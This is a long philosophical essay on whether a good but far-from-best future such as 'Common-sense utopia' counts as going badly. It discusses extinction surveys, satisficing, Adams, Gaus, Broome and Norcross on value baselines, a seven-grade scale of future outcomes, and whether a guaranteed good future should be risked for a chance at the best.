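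Going from no deaths to 80% of people dying adds four times as many deaths as going from 80% to everyone. People who think the second step is worse must care about something extinction would take away besides those lives. Schubert and colleagues describe them as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Some participants saw only the three outcomes. Others also read a reminder that humanity could have a long future unless it went extinct. Another group read that humanity, after recovering from any partial catastrophe, would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

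| Participants | Outcomes only | Reminder of the long term | Utopian future |
|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23% | 50% | 77% |
| US public | 19% | 39% | 67% |
| Oxford students | 37% | – | 77% |
| People who put existential risk first | 86% | – | 95% |

These figures leave out everyone who ranked the three outcomes in some other order. If those people are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the share who find it uniquely bad still rises from 19% to 67% in the British sample and from 16% to 60% in the US one. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that people who expected a better future judged extinction worse, with a correlation of 0.51.

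The number of deaths is the same in every version, so people's judgements do depend on the future that would be lost, though it is harder to say how much. Participants given the utopian version read that humanity would recover fully if 80% died, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Those who saw only the outcomes had to guess whether humanity would recover. Some of the increase may come from those details, or from participants working out what the researchers wanted to hear.

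The same team ran the US and Oxford replications, and no independent group appears to have repeated the experiment. The nearest follow-up is *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the original study. Between 66% and 70% of its US and Chinese participants called extinction within roughly a century bad, compared with 78% of Americans in 2019. Coleman and colleagues did not ask whether extinction was uniquely bad, but the reasons participants endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress, the duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who die.

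This only partly supports the comparative measure. The utopia that participants read about has no war, crime or sadness, and sounds much like Common-sense utopia. They thought losing it would be terrible, as an easygoing liberal would expect. Nobody asked them whether getting it would be disappointing if something vastly better had been possible.

### Whether the standard condemns every society

If a common-sense utopia scores close to zero, every society that has ever existed must score lower still. A standard that every society fails so badly can seem useless, or even insulting to people who have built something good.

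Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that a low score does not make a society worthless. They list moral outlooks on which today's world is in the middle of a catastrophe, including environmentalism, socialism, opposition to abortion, and the cosmopolitan view that millions of preventable child deaths are an emergency wherever they occur. People with these outlooks think the world has lost a significant part of the value it could have had. They can think this without believing that the world is worse than extinction, or even that it has got worse over time.

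Measuring against the best attainable future also keeps futures in the same order, even when their scores all round to zero. An airliner flies at less than a millionth of the speed of light, but it is still much faster than a bicycle.

A low score can also be a reason for hope. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone with severe chronic pain whose life is otherwise going well, just as researchers develop a fast and effective cure. That person can reasonably think that their quality of life is low but that a nearly ideal life is now within reach.

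The reply works for the scores but less well for the terms used to describe them. Moorhouse and MacAskill use "moral catastrophe" for any sufficiently large loss of value, so on a linear view a hundred billion wonderfully happy people could be living through one. Few people would call a future catastrophic just because a far better one was possible.

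## The case for judging a future by how good it is in itself

Moorhouse helped devise the percentage scale, but his remark about its "missing mood" is a good reason to be wary of it. His example was a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best. Our own world without any harm or pain might also be worth only a tiny fraction of the best possible future, yet few people would call that world barren.

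Moorhouse was worried about tone and did not give up the comparative measure. A defender of the absolute measure goes further and holds that the value of a future depends only on what happens in it. Suppose there were two copies of Common-sense utopia, with the same people living the same lives, but in one universe nobody could ever have left the solar system, and in the other 10²² stars were within reach. On a linear view, the first future may be close to the best attainable, while the second achieves almost none of the value it could have. But the lives in both go equally well, so if the first future went well, it is hard to see how empty stars could make the second go badly.

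Someone using the comparative measure can agree that the two futures are equally good and still say that more was lost in the second, but then it seems fair to ask them who lost it.

### Who could complain

Philosophers of religion have examined this question carefully. Leibniz held that a perfectly good God would create the best of all possible worlds, but Adams (1972) argued in *Must God Create the Best?* that God could create a lesser world and still be perfectly good.

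Adams assumed for the sake of argument that there is a best possible world, though he saw no good reason to believe it. If there is always a better world, every creator must fall short, and it would be unreasonable to blame one for doing so. Leibniz thought that God would then have created nothing, but Adams pointed out that this would also be worse than some alternatives. Adams set utilitarianism aside too, because anyone who thinks we must always bring about the best state of affairs we can has to agree with Leibniz that God must create the best possible world.

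His argument starts from the claim that only actual beings have rights. A creator therefore can't wrong the inhabitants of the best world by never creating them. That leaves the inhabitants of the lesser world, which Adams supposed would meet three conditions:

1. None of its inhabitants would exist in the best possible world.
2. None of them has a life so miserable that it would have been better for them never to have existed.
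3. Each of them is at least as happy as they would have been in any other world where they could have existed.

No inhabitant of such a world would have gained from a different choice, so the creator has not wronged or been unkind to them.

The third condition is demanding. A woman with a lifelong bad back would presumably have been happier in a world where her back was fine. She might object that God should never create a world containing anyone who would have been happier in another. Adams replied that if only the best world meets this standard, God would have had to create that world, and she would never have lived. This is a good reply to the general principle, but it does not answer a narrower complaint she could make, that God might have mended her back and left everything else alone.

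Much of this applies to Common-sense utopia. If history had led to the best attainable future instead, different people would have met and had different children, so almost none of the people in Common-sense utopia would have existed. Their lives are wonderful. They might complain about a flaw that someone could easily have fixed, but they could hardly complain about the galaxies that nobody settled. The people who might have lived in those galaxies never exist, so they can't complain either. The argument is weaker for people already alive when humanity settles on its course, because they exist either way and some of them might have had longer or better lives.

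Adams also discussed a hard case that critics had put to him. A couple want to raise a child with a severe intellectual disability, so before conceiving they take a drug that they know will cause one. They are rich and devoted, and the child is happy on the whole. Without the drug they would have had a different child, so by Adams's reasoning they have not wronged this one. Yet most people think the couple have done something wrong, and Adams agreed. One explanation is that it is wrong to create a being knowing that one could have created a more excellent one. If so, it would also be wrong to create a world knowing that one could have created a better one.

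Adams rejected this explanation. He pointed out that nobody thinks a man does wrong by breeding goldfish rather than dogs, although dogs are more intelligent and capable of greater satisfactions. He also thought that parents would do nothing wrong by choosing to have an ordinary child, even if a drug could give them a child with vastly superhuman intelligence and better prospects of happiness. In his view, the couple in the hard case did wrong because people should not knowingly have children whose capacities are notably below normal for human beings. This principle sets a minimum, but parents have no duty to go as far above it as possible.

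He based the minimum on God's purposes for human life, so anyone who does not share his religion needs another basis for it. The minimum also depends on what is normal. If most parents took the superhuman drug, the normal level would rise, and an ordinary child might fall below it.

The case also raises a more serious problem, because Adams accepted that the couple acted wrongly even though they wronged nobody. A generation that settled for Common-sense utopia when it could have had something far better might also have acted wrongly, even though nobody would have grounds to complain.

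Even a creator who wrongs nobody might show a defect of character by choosing a lesser world, and Plato suggested that the defect would be envy. Adams answered with the idea of grace, a disposition to love that does not depend on the loved person's merit. Parents don't usually love a child because the child is better than others they might have had. Someone thinking about the long-term future could likewise want it to contain people like us, without believing that such people are the best possible use of the universe's resources.

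Rowe denied in *Can God Be Free?* that God has this much latitude. He argued that if there is a best world God can create, God is not free to create any other, and that if God could always create a better one, no perfect God has created a world. These conclusions are about what a perfect being would do, so even if he is right, the lives in a lesser world are no worse for lacking a perfect creator.

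### Good enough

Economists first used the idea of satisficing, or choosing what is good enough, as a way to save effort. Someone selling a house may accept the first decent offer because waiting for a better one takes time and money. The seller is still trying to do as well as possible overall. In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote defended a more radical version, in which it can be reasonable to take less than the best even when the best is readily available. One of his examples is a fairy-tale hero who gets a wish and asks only that his family be comfortably off, and we don't think he is foolish for not asking for more.

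Philip Pettit, who debated the idea with Slote, objected that if being good enough is a reason to choose an option, it is equally a reason to choose a better one, which also has something more in its favour.

A satisficer also has to choose between a threshold set at a fixed amount of value and one set at a proportion of the best available option, a distinction that Chappell's *Willpower Satisficing* credits to Thomas Hurka. Common-sense utopia could easily pass a fixed threshold and still fall far short of 50% of the best. Satisficing therefore supports the absolute measure only if the threshold is fixed.

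Ben Bradley raised a worse problem in 2006. Suppose a future worth 100 is good enough and humanity is on course for one worth 150. Somebody sabotages this for no reason, leaving humanity with a future worth 100. On the simplest version of satisficing, the saboteur has done nothing wrong, because the result is good enough. Chappell calls this kind of verdict absurd, and it's hard to disagree.

He has probably the best answer to it. On his view, people may do less than the best only when doing better would be too much to ask of them. An act is permissible if no alternative would do more good either at an acceptable burden or at no greater burden than the act itself. In this invented example, morality can demand up to 5 units of effort:

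| Option | Value of the future | Effort | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 100 | 0 | No |
| Do nothing | 150 | 0 | No |
| Moderate effort | 300 | 4 | Yes |
| Heroic effort | 1,000 | 9 | Yes |

Sabotage is wrong because doing nothing is no harder and gives a better result. Doing nothing is also wrong, since a moderate effort would do more good and is not too much to ask. A heroic effort is admirable but optional.

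Chappell measures how demanding an act is by the willpower it takes, not by what the person gives up. He imagines someone who sets up a large automatic payment to charity while sleepwalking. Leaving the payment alone costs them as much as deciding to give the money, but it takes less willpower, so it can more easily be morally required. The limit on required effort can't be the same for everybody, because callous people who find it very hard to care about others would then have to do very little. Chappell therefore ties the limit to blame, by asking what a competent person with adequate moral concern might do. In *Satisficing consequentialism still doesn't satisfy*, Slater remains unconvinced that an effort limit can rescue the theory.

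Even if Chappell's repair works, it gives the absolute measure only limited help. If the people of Common-sense utopia could fill other galaxies with equally happy societies with almost no effort, and this would make the future better, his rule would require them to do it. If it took centuries of struggle, they might be free to stay at home, but the future in which they expanded would still be better. Chappell himself thinks that people ought to do the most good they can, in the sense of "ought" that concerns what we have most reason to do.

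### How much people want in a perfect world

Slote's hero is not unusual. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked people how much of various good things they would choose if they could have any amount. The first study had 2,392 participants in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. The second had 5,650 participants in 27 countries, after the researchers excluded people who lived elsewhere or failed an attention check.

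Participants chose their ideal levels of health, freedom, happiness, pleasure and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100. For happiness, 100 meant "only happiness, no sadness ever". They wrote down their ideal IQ and how long they would choose to live, first with normal ageing and then with a pill that gave them eternal youth. They also rated nine features of an ideal society in their own country, including morality, equality of opportunity and the absence of crime.

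For themselves, people typically wanted about 70% to 80% of the maximum. In the first study, more than a third chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose perfect happiness. The average ideal IQ was about 123, compared with a population average of 100. Even assuming eternal youth, people chose a median lifespan of 120 years, and only 29% wanted to live for ever.

The answers varied a good deal between countries. These are some of the results from the second study, with averages for the first three columns and medians for lifespan:

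| Country | Ideal for self (0–100) | Ideal for society (0–100) | Ideal IQ | Years of life, normal ageing | Years of life, eternal youth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 64 | 61 | 132 | 88 | 100 |
| Japan | 71 | 71 | 124 | 85 | 100 |
| Peru | 75 | 64 | 128 | 88.5 | 500 |
| United States | 81 | 79 | 134 | 95 | 250 |
| Mexico | 84 | 72 | 130 | 85 | 110 |

Some of these figures are unreliable. For example, the Peruvian median for life with eternal youth was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second.

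Hornsey and colleagues had predicted more moderate ideals in cultures they call holistic, where traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism encourage people to see good and bad as connected. In the second study, people in these cultures chose an average of 72 for themselves, compared with 78 elsewhere. They also chose shorter lifespans when offered eternal youth, with a median of 100 years compared with 150. A habit of avoiding the ends of a scale could explain some of the first difference but not the second, because people wrote in the lifespan themselves. Ideals for society did not differ reliably between the two groups.

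Later research also found that few people want the maximum. *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* (Krys, Kostoula and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of about 13,000 people in 49 countries. Only around 15% put their ideal level of happiness at the top of the scale, and about a quarter did not want to be happier than they already were, although they were below the maximum. Ideal levels tended to be higher in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Most of the philosophers who write about the best attainable future live in such societies, so they may overestimate how widely people share the feeling that more is always better.

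Still, having a moderate ideal differs from being satisfied with less than one's ideal. Someone who chooses 75 out of 100 for happiness may think a life with no sadness would be worse, because they would never grieve for anybody. For that person 75 is the best level, and a future that provided it would get the highest possible rating. The surveys therefore better support the easygoing liberal's view that something close to the best is within reach than the view that distance from the best doesn't matter.

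The survey answers also cannot show what is valuable. The median ideal lifespan, assuming normal ageing, was 90 years, only a little above present life expectancy, and people in 1700 might well have named a lower figure. People's circumstances can limit what they wish for, as the example of engineered contentment suggested. And the questions concerned only a single life or a single country. Someone who wants to live only 120 years can still think a thousand such lives are better than one, which is all a linear view requires.

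### Improving the ship

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* opens by comparing humanity's search for a near-best future to a voyage to find an island. In the online discussion, a reader named Rafael preferred to think of society as the ship, drifting through better and worse regions of the sea. He thought the priority should be improving the ship so that it reliably moves towards better regions.

Rafael leaned towards total utilitarianism, agreed that near-best futures are rare, and favoured quite ambitious changes to institutions, technology and even human moral psychology. He objected that, on Moorhouse and MacAskill's own analysis, people who aim for a near-best future will probably miss it, as will people who work on improving society, but the second group will have made life better along the way.

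Moorhouse agreed that the island metaphor could mislead. We can ask how well things are going on board before the ship arrives, or after it has missed the island. Futures may not divide neatly into success and failure, and the value of the voyage may depend partly on the route. He also accepted that the plan with the highest chance of a great future could be a bad plan overall, such as concentrating power massively and hoping that whoever held it made the right decisions, but he did not think anyone was recommending that. He saw asking whether an action makes great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for raising expected value, like Maxipok, and thought people should judge it by how well it does so.

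Moorhouse hoped that aiming for a great future and making steady improvements would mostly require similar actions. Concentrated power, for instance, looks bad for both. Rafael then pointed him to *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, a book by the political philosopher Gerald Gaus about cases where the two require different actions.

Gaus (2018) explains the problem using a mountain range, in which height represents how just a society is and horizontal position represents how closely its arrangements resemble those of the ideal society. Because laws and institutions affect one another, the range has many peaks, and a society may have to become less just for a while to get closer to the ideal. The *Introduction to Symposium on Gerald Gaus' The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2017) quotes his account of "The Choice" between "relatively certain (perhaps large) local improvements in justice" and the pursuit of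 a much less certain ideal.

Suppose six possible societies stand in a row, each one reform away from its neighbours, with justice scores of 60, 50, 40, 30, 70 and 100. A society that starts at 50 can move left and reach 60 with a single reform. To reach the ideal at 100, it must move right, through 40 and then 30. If it might get stuck at 30, with a probability p of getting all the way, the expected score is

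100p + 30(1 − p)

This is more than 60 only if p is above about 43%, and the calculation leaves out any suffering along the way. Gaus doubts that we know enough about societies very different from our own to be confident of odds like these. People can understand arrangements similar to their own fairly well, but they understand very different ones poorly. A more diverse society may understand more of these unfamiliar arrangements, though its members will disagree about what they are looking for.

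The Niskanen Center's *Political Idealism Leads Us Astray*, a review of Gaus's book, compares improving society to climbing. Climbers can tell which way is up without knowing where Everest is, but if they only ever go up, they may end on a small hill. Gaus still thinks "just go up" is the better rule, because pursuing an ideal can mean making society worse now for the sake of a summit that may not be where people think it is.

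The best practical argument for the absolute measure may be that people can often tell that one nearby society is better than another, whereas scoring either as a percentage of the best attainable future requires estimating how good that future would be. People also don't always have to choose between the two approaches, since curing a disease or preventing a war is an improvement now and probably brings society closer to almost any ideal.

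However, Gaus's argument is about how to choose a direction when nobody can see far ahead, and someone who follows his advice can still regret ending up in a future that is better than those close to it but worse than others further away. Common-sense utopia could be such a future. Its people are free, happy and at peace, so almost any large change would seem to them to make things worse, and if they accepted only changes that seemed like improvements, they would stay where they were.

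## Does falling short of the best mean a future went badly?

Suppose humanity reaches Common-sense utopia and stays there until the stars burn out. Someone could know exactly how happy everyone had been and exactly what humanity could have done instead, and still not know whether the future went badly.

The philosopher John Broome's view of goodness explains why. In *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, Broome (1993) argues that someone who knew, for every pair of things, which was better would know everything about goodness. Calling something good is saying that it is better than some standard, which is often obvious from the context. For example, "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it.

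Not every property works like this. "The Mississippi is wide" means that it is wider than a typical river, but "an electron has no width" doesn't just mean that nothing is narrower. Width has a true zero, and Broome thinks goodness does not. Brogan had already argued in *The Fundamental Value Universal* (1919) that "all value facts are facts about betterness", although most earlier writers had assumed that goodness was more basic.

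Broome's main example is Thomas Nagel's question of whether it is terrible to die at 82, given that it is worse to die at 24. Broome calls this "an almost empty question" because dying at 82 is better than dying sooner and worse than living longer, and there is no further fact about how bad it is. If he is right, the historian's question is almost empty too. Common-sense utopia is better than extinction and worse than the best feasible future, and the historian only has to decide which comparison to make.

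### Where to put the neutral level

Calling a whole future good or bad requires a neutral level. The four baselines that writers on the long-term future have used are all candidates, and so is a world of neutral lives:

| Neutral level | A future is good if it is better than... | Verdict on Common-sense utopia |
|---|---|---|
| No further lives | near-term extinction | Good on most views |
| A world of neutral lives | the same number of lives that are neither good nor bad for the people living them | Good |
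| The present continued | today's world, prolonged for as long | Good |
| The average alternative | the probability-weighted average of what might have happened instead | Often bad on a linear view |
| The best feasible future | the luckiest future in ten thousand | Bad on a linear view |

If we set the neutral level at the best feasible future, about 9,999 futures in every 10,000 are bad by definition. Few people use the word "bad" like that. If we set it at the present instead, a future slightly worse than today would count as bad, even though it could contain trillions of people who were glad to be alive.

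Judging a future against "no further lives" can give a different answer from judging it against "a world of neutral lives". According to Bykvist (2007), Broome's later work sets the neutral level for existence above the level at which a life is neutral for the person living it. On this view, adding someone whose life is only slightly good for them makes the world worse. Forethought mentions one way to make sense of this, which is to combine total utilitarianism with the belief that death is bad in itself. Each new life then has to make up for the death that will end it.

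On a view of this kind, the value of a future compared with no further lives is

V = n × (w − c)

where n is the number of people, w is the wellbeing of each, and c is the level a life must reach before adding it improves the world. Suppose a life at 0 is neutral for the person living it, and c is 10. A generation of a hundred billion people at 80 is then worth 7 trillion. A drab generation of the same size, with everyone at 5, is worth minus 500 billion, although each of those people has a life that is good for them. The drab future is good compared with neutral lives and bad compared with no further lives.

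Common-sense utopia passes both tests easily. It would be bad by this formula only if c were so high that even a wonderfully happy life fell below it. Bykvist points out a different drawback of the view, that a large enough population just above the neutral level counts as better than a smaller one living very well. With these figures, more than 7 trillion people at 11 would be better than the hundred billion at 80. Both futures would still be good, though Common-sense utopia would be the worse of the two.

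Some people will feel that one of these levels must be the real zero. Broome discusses this feeling in connection with Derek Parfit, who seems to have thought of a life worth living as one that is better than an empty life, meaning a life that contains no pleasure, pain or anything else good or bad. Pain has a natural zero, so perhaps goodness gets one from it. Broome replies with the case of someone who is unconscious throughout her life. We can sensibly ask whether it would have been better if she had never lived, and we might plausibly answer yes. If an empty life were neutral by definition, we could not sensibly ask this. He concludes that wellbeing has a natural zero but goodness does not.

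The natural zero is more appealing for a whole future than for a single life. A future with nobody in it contains no pleasure or pain and no further lives, so two of the candidates for zero coincide. This may be why most people readily call Common-sense utopia good without adding "compared with extinction". Someone who values untouched wilderness, or the completion of human projects, can still doubt that an empty future is neutral.

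### Can "better" do all the work?

Some definitions of "good" in terms of "better" give odd results when every option is good. Broome describes one from Richard Jeffrey's work on decision theory, in which a proposition is good if it is better than its negation. Suppose every future open to humanity is wonderful, and Common-sense utopia is the least wonderful. Not reaching it would then be better than reaching it, so by this definition reaching it would be bad. The definition therefore rules out the view that all the available futures are good, even though that view seems reasonable.

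Philosophers have tried to avoid this kind of result. In *Still Not 'Good' in Terms of 'Better'*, Gustafsson (2016) notes that earlier definitions exclude some reasonable theories of value simply by how they define the words. Erik Carlson proposed new definitions in *'Good' in Terms of 'Better'* that he claimed avoid this fault, but Gustafsson is not persuaded. Broome's account is more flexible than Jeffrey's because the standard of comparison need not be the negation. If every available future is wonderful, we can compare them all with extinction and call them all good.

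In *Detaching Betterness From Value*, Rønnow-Rasmussen (2023) gives examples meant to show that one thing can be better than another without being good in any sense. If he is right, we cannot infer from "the best feasible future is better than Common-sense utopia" that either future is good, or that either is bad.

People who think that goodness comes first can also accept the comparative measure. In *Rethinking the Good*, Temkin contrasts two approaches to the goodness of outcomes. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on what it contains. On the Essentially Comparative View, what matters in judging an outcome can depend on which alternative it is compared with. The comparative measure does not depend on the Essentially Comparative View. A total utilitarian can add up the wellbeing in each future, then divide one total by the other. Even if Common-sense utopia's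 share of the best attainable total is tiny, that does not reduce the wellbeing it contains.

### Better than what?

The philosopher Alastair Norcross has asked the same question about actions. In *Good and bad actions* (1997), he argues that consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, can only call an action better or worse than its possible alternatives. It seems natural to call an action good if it makes the world better, but that definition needs something to compare the resulting world with. In *Utility, Determinism, and Possibility* (2008), Norcross tests several possible comparisons and finds a counterexample to each.

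A future that is worse than the present may still have gone well, so "better than it was before" is a questionable standard. Norcross imagines a doctor-like figure, Agent, whose patient is dying in growing pain. The best drugs available only slow the increase in pain. The world is worse after Agent gives the drugs than it was before, yet giving them is plainly a good thing to do. Similarly, if a disaster that nobody could prevent were about to make most of the Earth uninhabitable, the best attainable future might be worse than the present, and people who achieved it would have done very well.

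Being better than what would otherwise have happened is not enough to make an action or a future good. For example, an agent faces ten buttons, labelled 0 to 9, each of which kills that number of people. If nobody presses a button, ten people die. The agent hates people and would have let all ten die, but presses 9 because killing feels more personal. One more person survives than otherwise would have, but nobody would call the action good. Similarly, a regime that had been planning to destroy humanity would not make the future good by keeping everyone alive in misery.

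The third answer is "as good as possible". Ten people are in a burning building, and Agent can bring them out only one at a time, with great effort and danger. Agent saves nine and stops, burned and exhausted, although Agent could have saved the tenth. Saving nine falls short of the best, but it would be very strange to call it a bad action.

Norcross concludes that an action is good if it is better than the appropriate alternative, and that the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. He imagines the businessman Ross Perot giving $1,000 to homeless people in Dallas. Compared with leaving the money in the bank, this is good. But suppose Perot had meant to spend it on finishing a dam for a village in Somalia, and twenty children die of thirst because of the delay. If someone asks whether it was good to divert the money, the natural answer is no. Both judgments can be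 true because each is relative to a different alternative.

Norcross is writing about actions, and nobody chooses a whole future the way someone chooses a button. Still, people seem to use "the future went badly" in much the same way. Common-sense utopia would sound like a triumph to people who had spent the evening discussing nuclear war, but the same people might call it a terrible waste after an evening discussing 10²² unused stars, without having changed their minds about anything.

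A future is not bad just because we can describe a better one. Norcross gives the example of comic-book fans who have spent hours imagining that their friend Ben has Spider-Man's powers. Ben arrives late, having driven through heavy traffic to help his grandmother after a fall. His friends tell him he harmed her, since he would have reached her much sooner by swinging between buildings. Although they have discussed this alternative at length, it is not an appropriate one to compare with what he did, perhaps because he can't do it.

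The best feasible future may be a little like Ben's superpowers. Reaching it would take extraordinary luck, and some of that luck may come from chaotic events that nobody could have controlled. This makes it a doubtful standard for judging how well people did with the choices they had, though it can still be a reasonable measure of how much value was possible.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong objected that Norcross needs to explain how context makes one alternative appropriate and another not. In *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance* (2025), Norcross replies that people in a conversation often have a rough, unspoken agreement about how good an action has to be. He compares this to politeness, which many people once thought had a single universal standard. He does not offer a full set of rules, and it is hard to see how he could, since two people discussing the same future may have different standards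 in mind.

However, Norcross also thinks that the word matters less than we might expect. In a version of the button case with a hundred levels of pain, he says that anyone who knows all the options already has "all the information about the morality of the choice", so calling the action a harm or a benefit adds nothing. The historian could likewise write that the future was far better than extinction and far worse than a settled universe, without using the word "badly".

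### Bad, disappointing or wrong

We can't conclude that a future is bad, that it is disappointing, or that somebody did wrong just because it achieved only a small fraction of the value of the best attainable future. People who hear that fraction may still draw these conclusions.

The claim that **the future is bad** requires a neutral level that the future falls below. If extinction counts as zero, even a small positive score means that the future is better than extinction. So anyone who calls Common-sense utopia bad has to argue for a higher neutral level or find something in it terrible enough to outweigh a hundred billion happy lives.

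People may really have a weaker claim in mind, that missing out on a better future is bad even if the future we get is good. Broome imagines that you win a lottery, but because of a computer glitch you never hear about it or receive the prize. The glitch is bad for you, even though it causes you no bad experience, because your life would otherwise have gone better. It doesn't follow that your life is bad. Likewise, a decision that closed off the other galaxies for ever could be a very bad event, and the future after it could still be good.

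**A future is disappointing** only if people had reason to expect something better. In another of Norcross's examples, a father's will leaves his child half his estate. Without a will, the child would have received everything. The will seems to harm the child if the child had been planning to invest the whole estate, but it seems to be a benefit if we have just been discussing how badly the child treated the father and how little the child deserves.

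A future worth less than its expected value need not be disappointing in this sense. A lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning £500,000 is worth 50 pence on average, but nearly every buyer gets less than that, as they should have expected. The future may be similar on a linear view. If there is a 1% chance of the best feasible future and a 99% chance of Common-sense utopia, then Common-sense utopia is worth far less than the average, even though it is by far the most likely outcome. Disappointment makes more sense if the better future was probable, or if somebody had been counting on it.

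**Somebody did wrong** only if a person or group could have brought about something better and had a duty to do so. Consequentialism imposes a very strong duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* defines consequentialism as the view that people ought always to do whatever would be best.

A poor score does not show that anyone acted wrongly. Norcross describes a kindergarten teacher, Mary, who loses part of her leg in an explosion that traps two children in a burning room. She ties a tourniquet, hops into the room and saves one child, but the other dies before she can return. With both legs she could have saved both children, so the result is much worse than it might have been, but she did the best she could.

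A whole future is also the work of billions of people over many centuries. Each of them might do the best they can, given what everyone else does, and the result could still fall far short of what they could have achieved together. Suppose settling the galaxies required a thousand nations to cooperate, and any nation that tried alone would only waste its money. If none tried, no nation could have done better by acting differently on its own. Blaming the group for failing to organise itself requires a further claim about what groups are obliged to do.

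### Two facts on one scale

We can record both how far a future falls short of the best attainable and what it would be like to live in. Writers on AI risk published a scale in 2022 that partly does this. It has seven grades and uses "reachable universe" to mean the part we could settle before meeting the borders of an advanced alien civilisation.

| Grade | What qualifies |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
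| Weak Utopia | Less than 95%, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious human civilisations |
| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience |
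| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe, but not as bad as Strong Dystopia |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as is physically possible |

Only the top grade is defined as a share of potential value. The next two are defined by lives that a reader can picture, and a future is a dystopia if it is worse than an empty universe. A future can therefore lose much of its potential value and still be a utopia.

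The scale's creators applied it to a world in which humanity never builds superintelligent AI and no aliens take over. Their rough guesses amount to a 14% chance of Strong Utopia and a 68% chance of Weak Utopia. They still thought this world would be a huge tragedy compared with how well the future could go. One can consistently expect a utopia and regret it, as long as the regret is specifically about missing a much better future.

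A total utilitarian would have to grade Common-sense utopia as Conscious Meh, which is surprisingly low. The scale describes familiar kinds of life but assumes that those lives fill the whole reachable universe, and a single solar system of wonderfully happy people contains far less total wellbeing than 10²² solar systems of fairly happy ones.

Bounded total utilitarianism narrows the gap between the two futures but leaves them in the same order, so common-sense utopia could have 80% of the attainable value and still be Conscious Meh. It would be at least Pretty Good only on a view that gave more weight to how well people live than to how many there are. A fairer test of its quality would compare it with a benchmark of the same size, such as a hundred billion people with typical, fairly happy lives, and it would clearly pass.

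The top grade depends on the share of attainable value a future achieves, however small the total. If an unstoppable disaster limited humanity to at most fifty hard years, a future that achieved 95% of the value attainable in that time would count as a Strong Utopia. The share is also hard to estimate. One reader started assigning probabilities to the grades but stopped, unsure what "value" meant. The reply was to use one's own idea of which outcomes are better. This is reasonable, but two people may then give the same future very different shares even if they agree about every life in it.

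A description of the lives alone would leave out the good that people could have done but didn't. However happy the people of Common-sense utopia were, they could not know from their happiness how much good they could do by sending ships to other stars, or what they might be putting at risk.

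## Should a guaranteed good future be risked for a chance at the best?

People who agree on how Common-sense utopia compares with extinction and with the best feasible future may still disagree about the word "badly", but that disagreement is only verbal. The comparison itself affects which prospects are better. Suppose Common-sense utopia scores 1%, meaning that it is exactly as good as a 1% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. A 1.1% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, is then better than Common-sense utopia for certain. Anyone who finds this unbelievable must either reject the score or hold that people may sometimes refuse the better prospect.

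### The intuition against gambling

Moorhouse and MacAskill of Forethought write that, if near-best futures are rare, we should prefer a 60% chance of one and a 40% chance of extinction to the certainty of many truly wonderful futures. The risk of extinction rises to 90% in *how hard to achieve is eutopia*, where they admit that their intuitions strongly favour keeping Common-sense utopia. *Beyond Existential Risk* raises it to 99.9%, and the authors concede that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future could be good enough to justify that risk.

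Long odds only partly explain the discomfort. Many people would probably refuse to swap a guaranteed Common-sense utopia for a coin toss between extinction and three solar systems that are just as happy, even though the coin toss offers one and a half times as much wellbeing on average.

People who prefer the guaranteed good future may be cautious, or they may doubt that more happy solar systems add so much value. *Beyond Existential Risk* helps to separate these explanations with two choices about a single life. In both, the safe option is ten years as good as the best experiences you have ever had. The alternative in the first choice is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years that are neither good nor bad. In the second, it is three days of the best possible experience for certain, then neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. The authors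 think the safe option is better in both cases, or at least not clearly worse. Caution can't explain preferring it to the three days, because neither option involves risk. People seem to doubt that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have had.

The authors add that we may lack imagination. The choices also concern one person's experiences, whereas on a linear view most of the value at stake comes from the number of people.

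Moorhouse and MacAskill give two reasons for overruling their intuition about the 10% gamble. A single unnoticed flaw could remove most of a future's value, and most plausible moral views are fussy. The first reason is much weaker if we imagine Common-sense utopia with its hidden flaws fixed. The argument then depends on which moral views would still give that future a low score.

### Which views accept the gamble

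A linear view accepts all of these gambles. If Common-sense utopia is one part in 10²² as good as the best future, even a 0.001% chance of the best is worth 10¹⁷ times as much as a guaranteed Common-sense utopia. A linear view might also risk a civilisation that had filled every galaxy. If the best uses of matter and energy produce a hundred times as much value as the ones that civilisation chose, its future is only 1% as good as the best. Forethought thinks gaps of this kind are likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* is more cautious, partly because sensations such as brightness grow much more slowly than the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

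A limit on the value of the whole universe doesn't necessarily change the answer. Let one unit of good be the amount in Common-sense utopia, and let a universe containing T units have the value

f(T) = T / (T + 1)

In an otherwise empty universe, Common-sense utopia is worth ½ and the best feasible future, with 10²² units, is worth almost 1, so risking the first for the second requires a chance of success above 50%. But if aliens elsewhere have already created 10³⁰ units, the best future adds almost exactly 10²² times as much value as Common-sense utopia, and a chance of about one in 10²² is again enough. Whether to gamble would depend on how many happy aliens live beyond our view, and *Beyond Existential Risk* calls that kind of dependence absurd.

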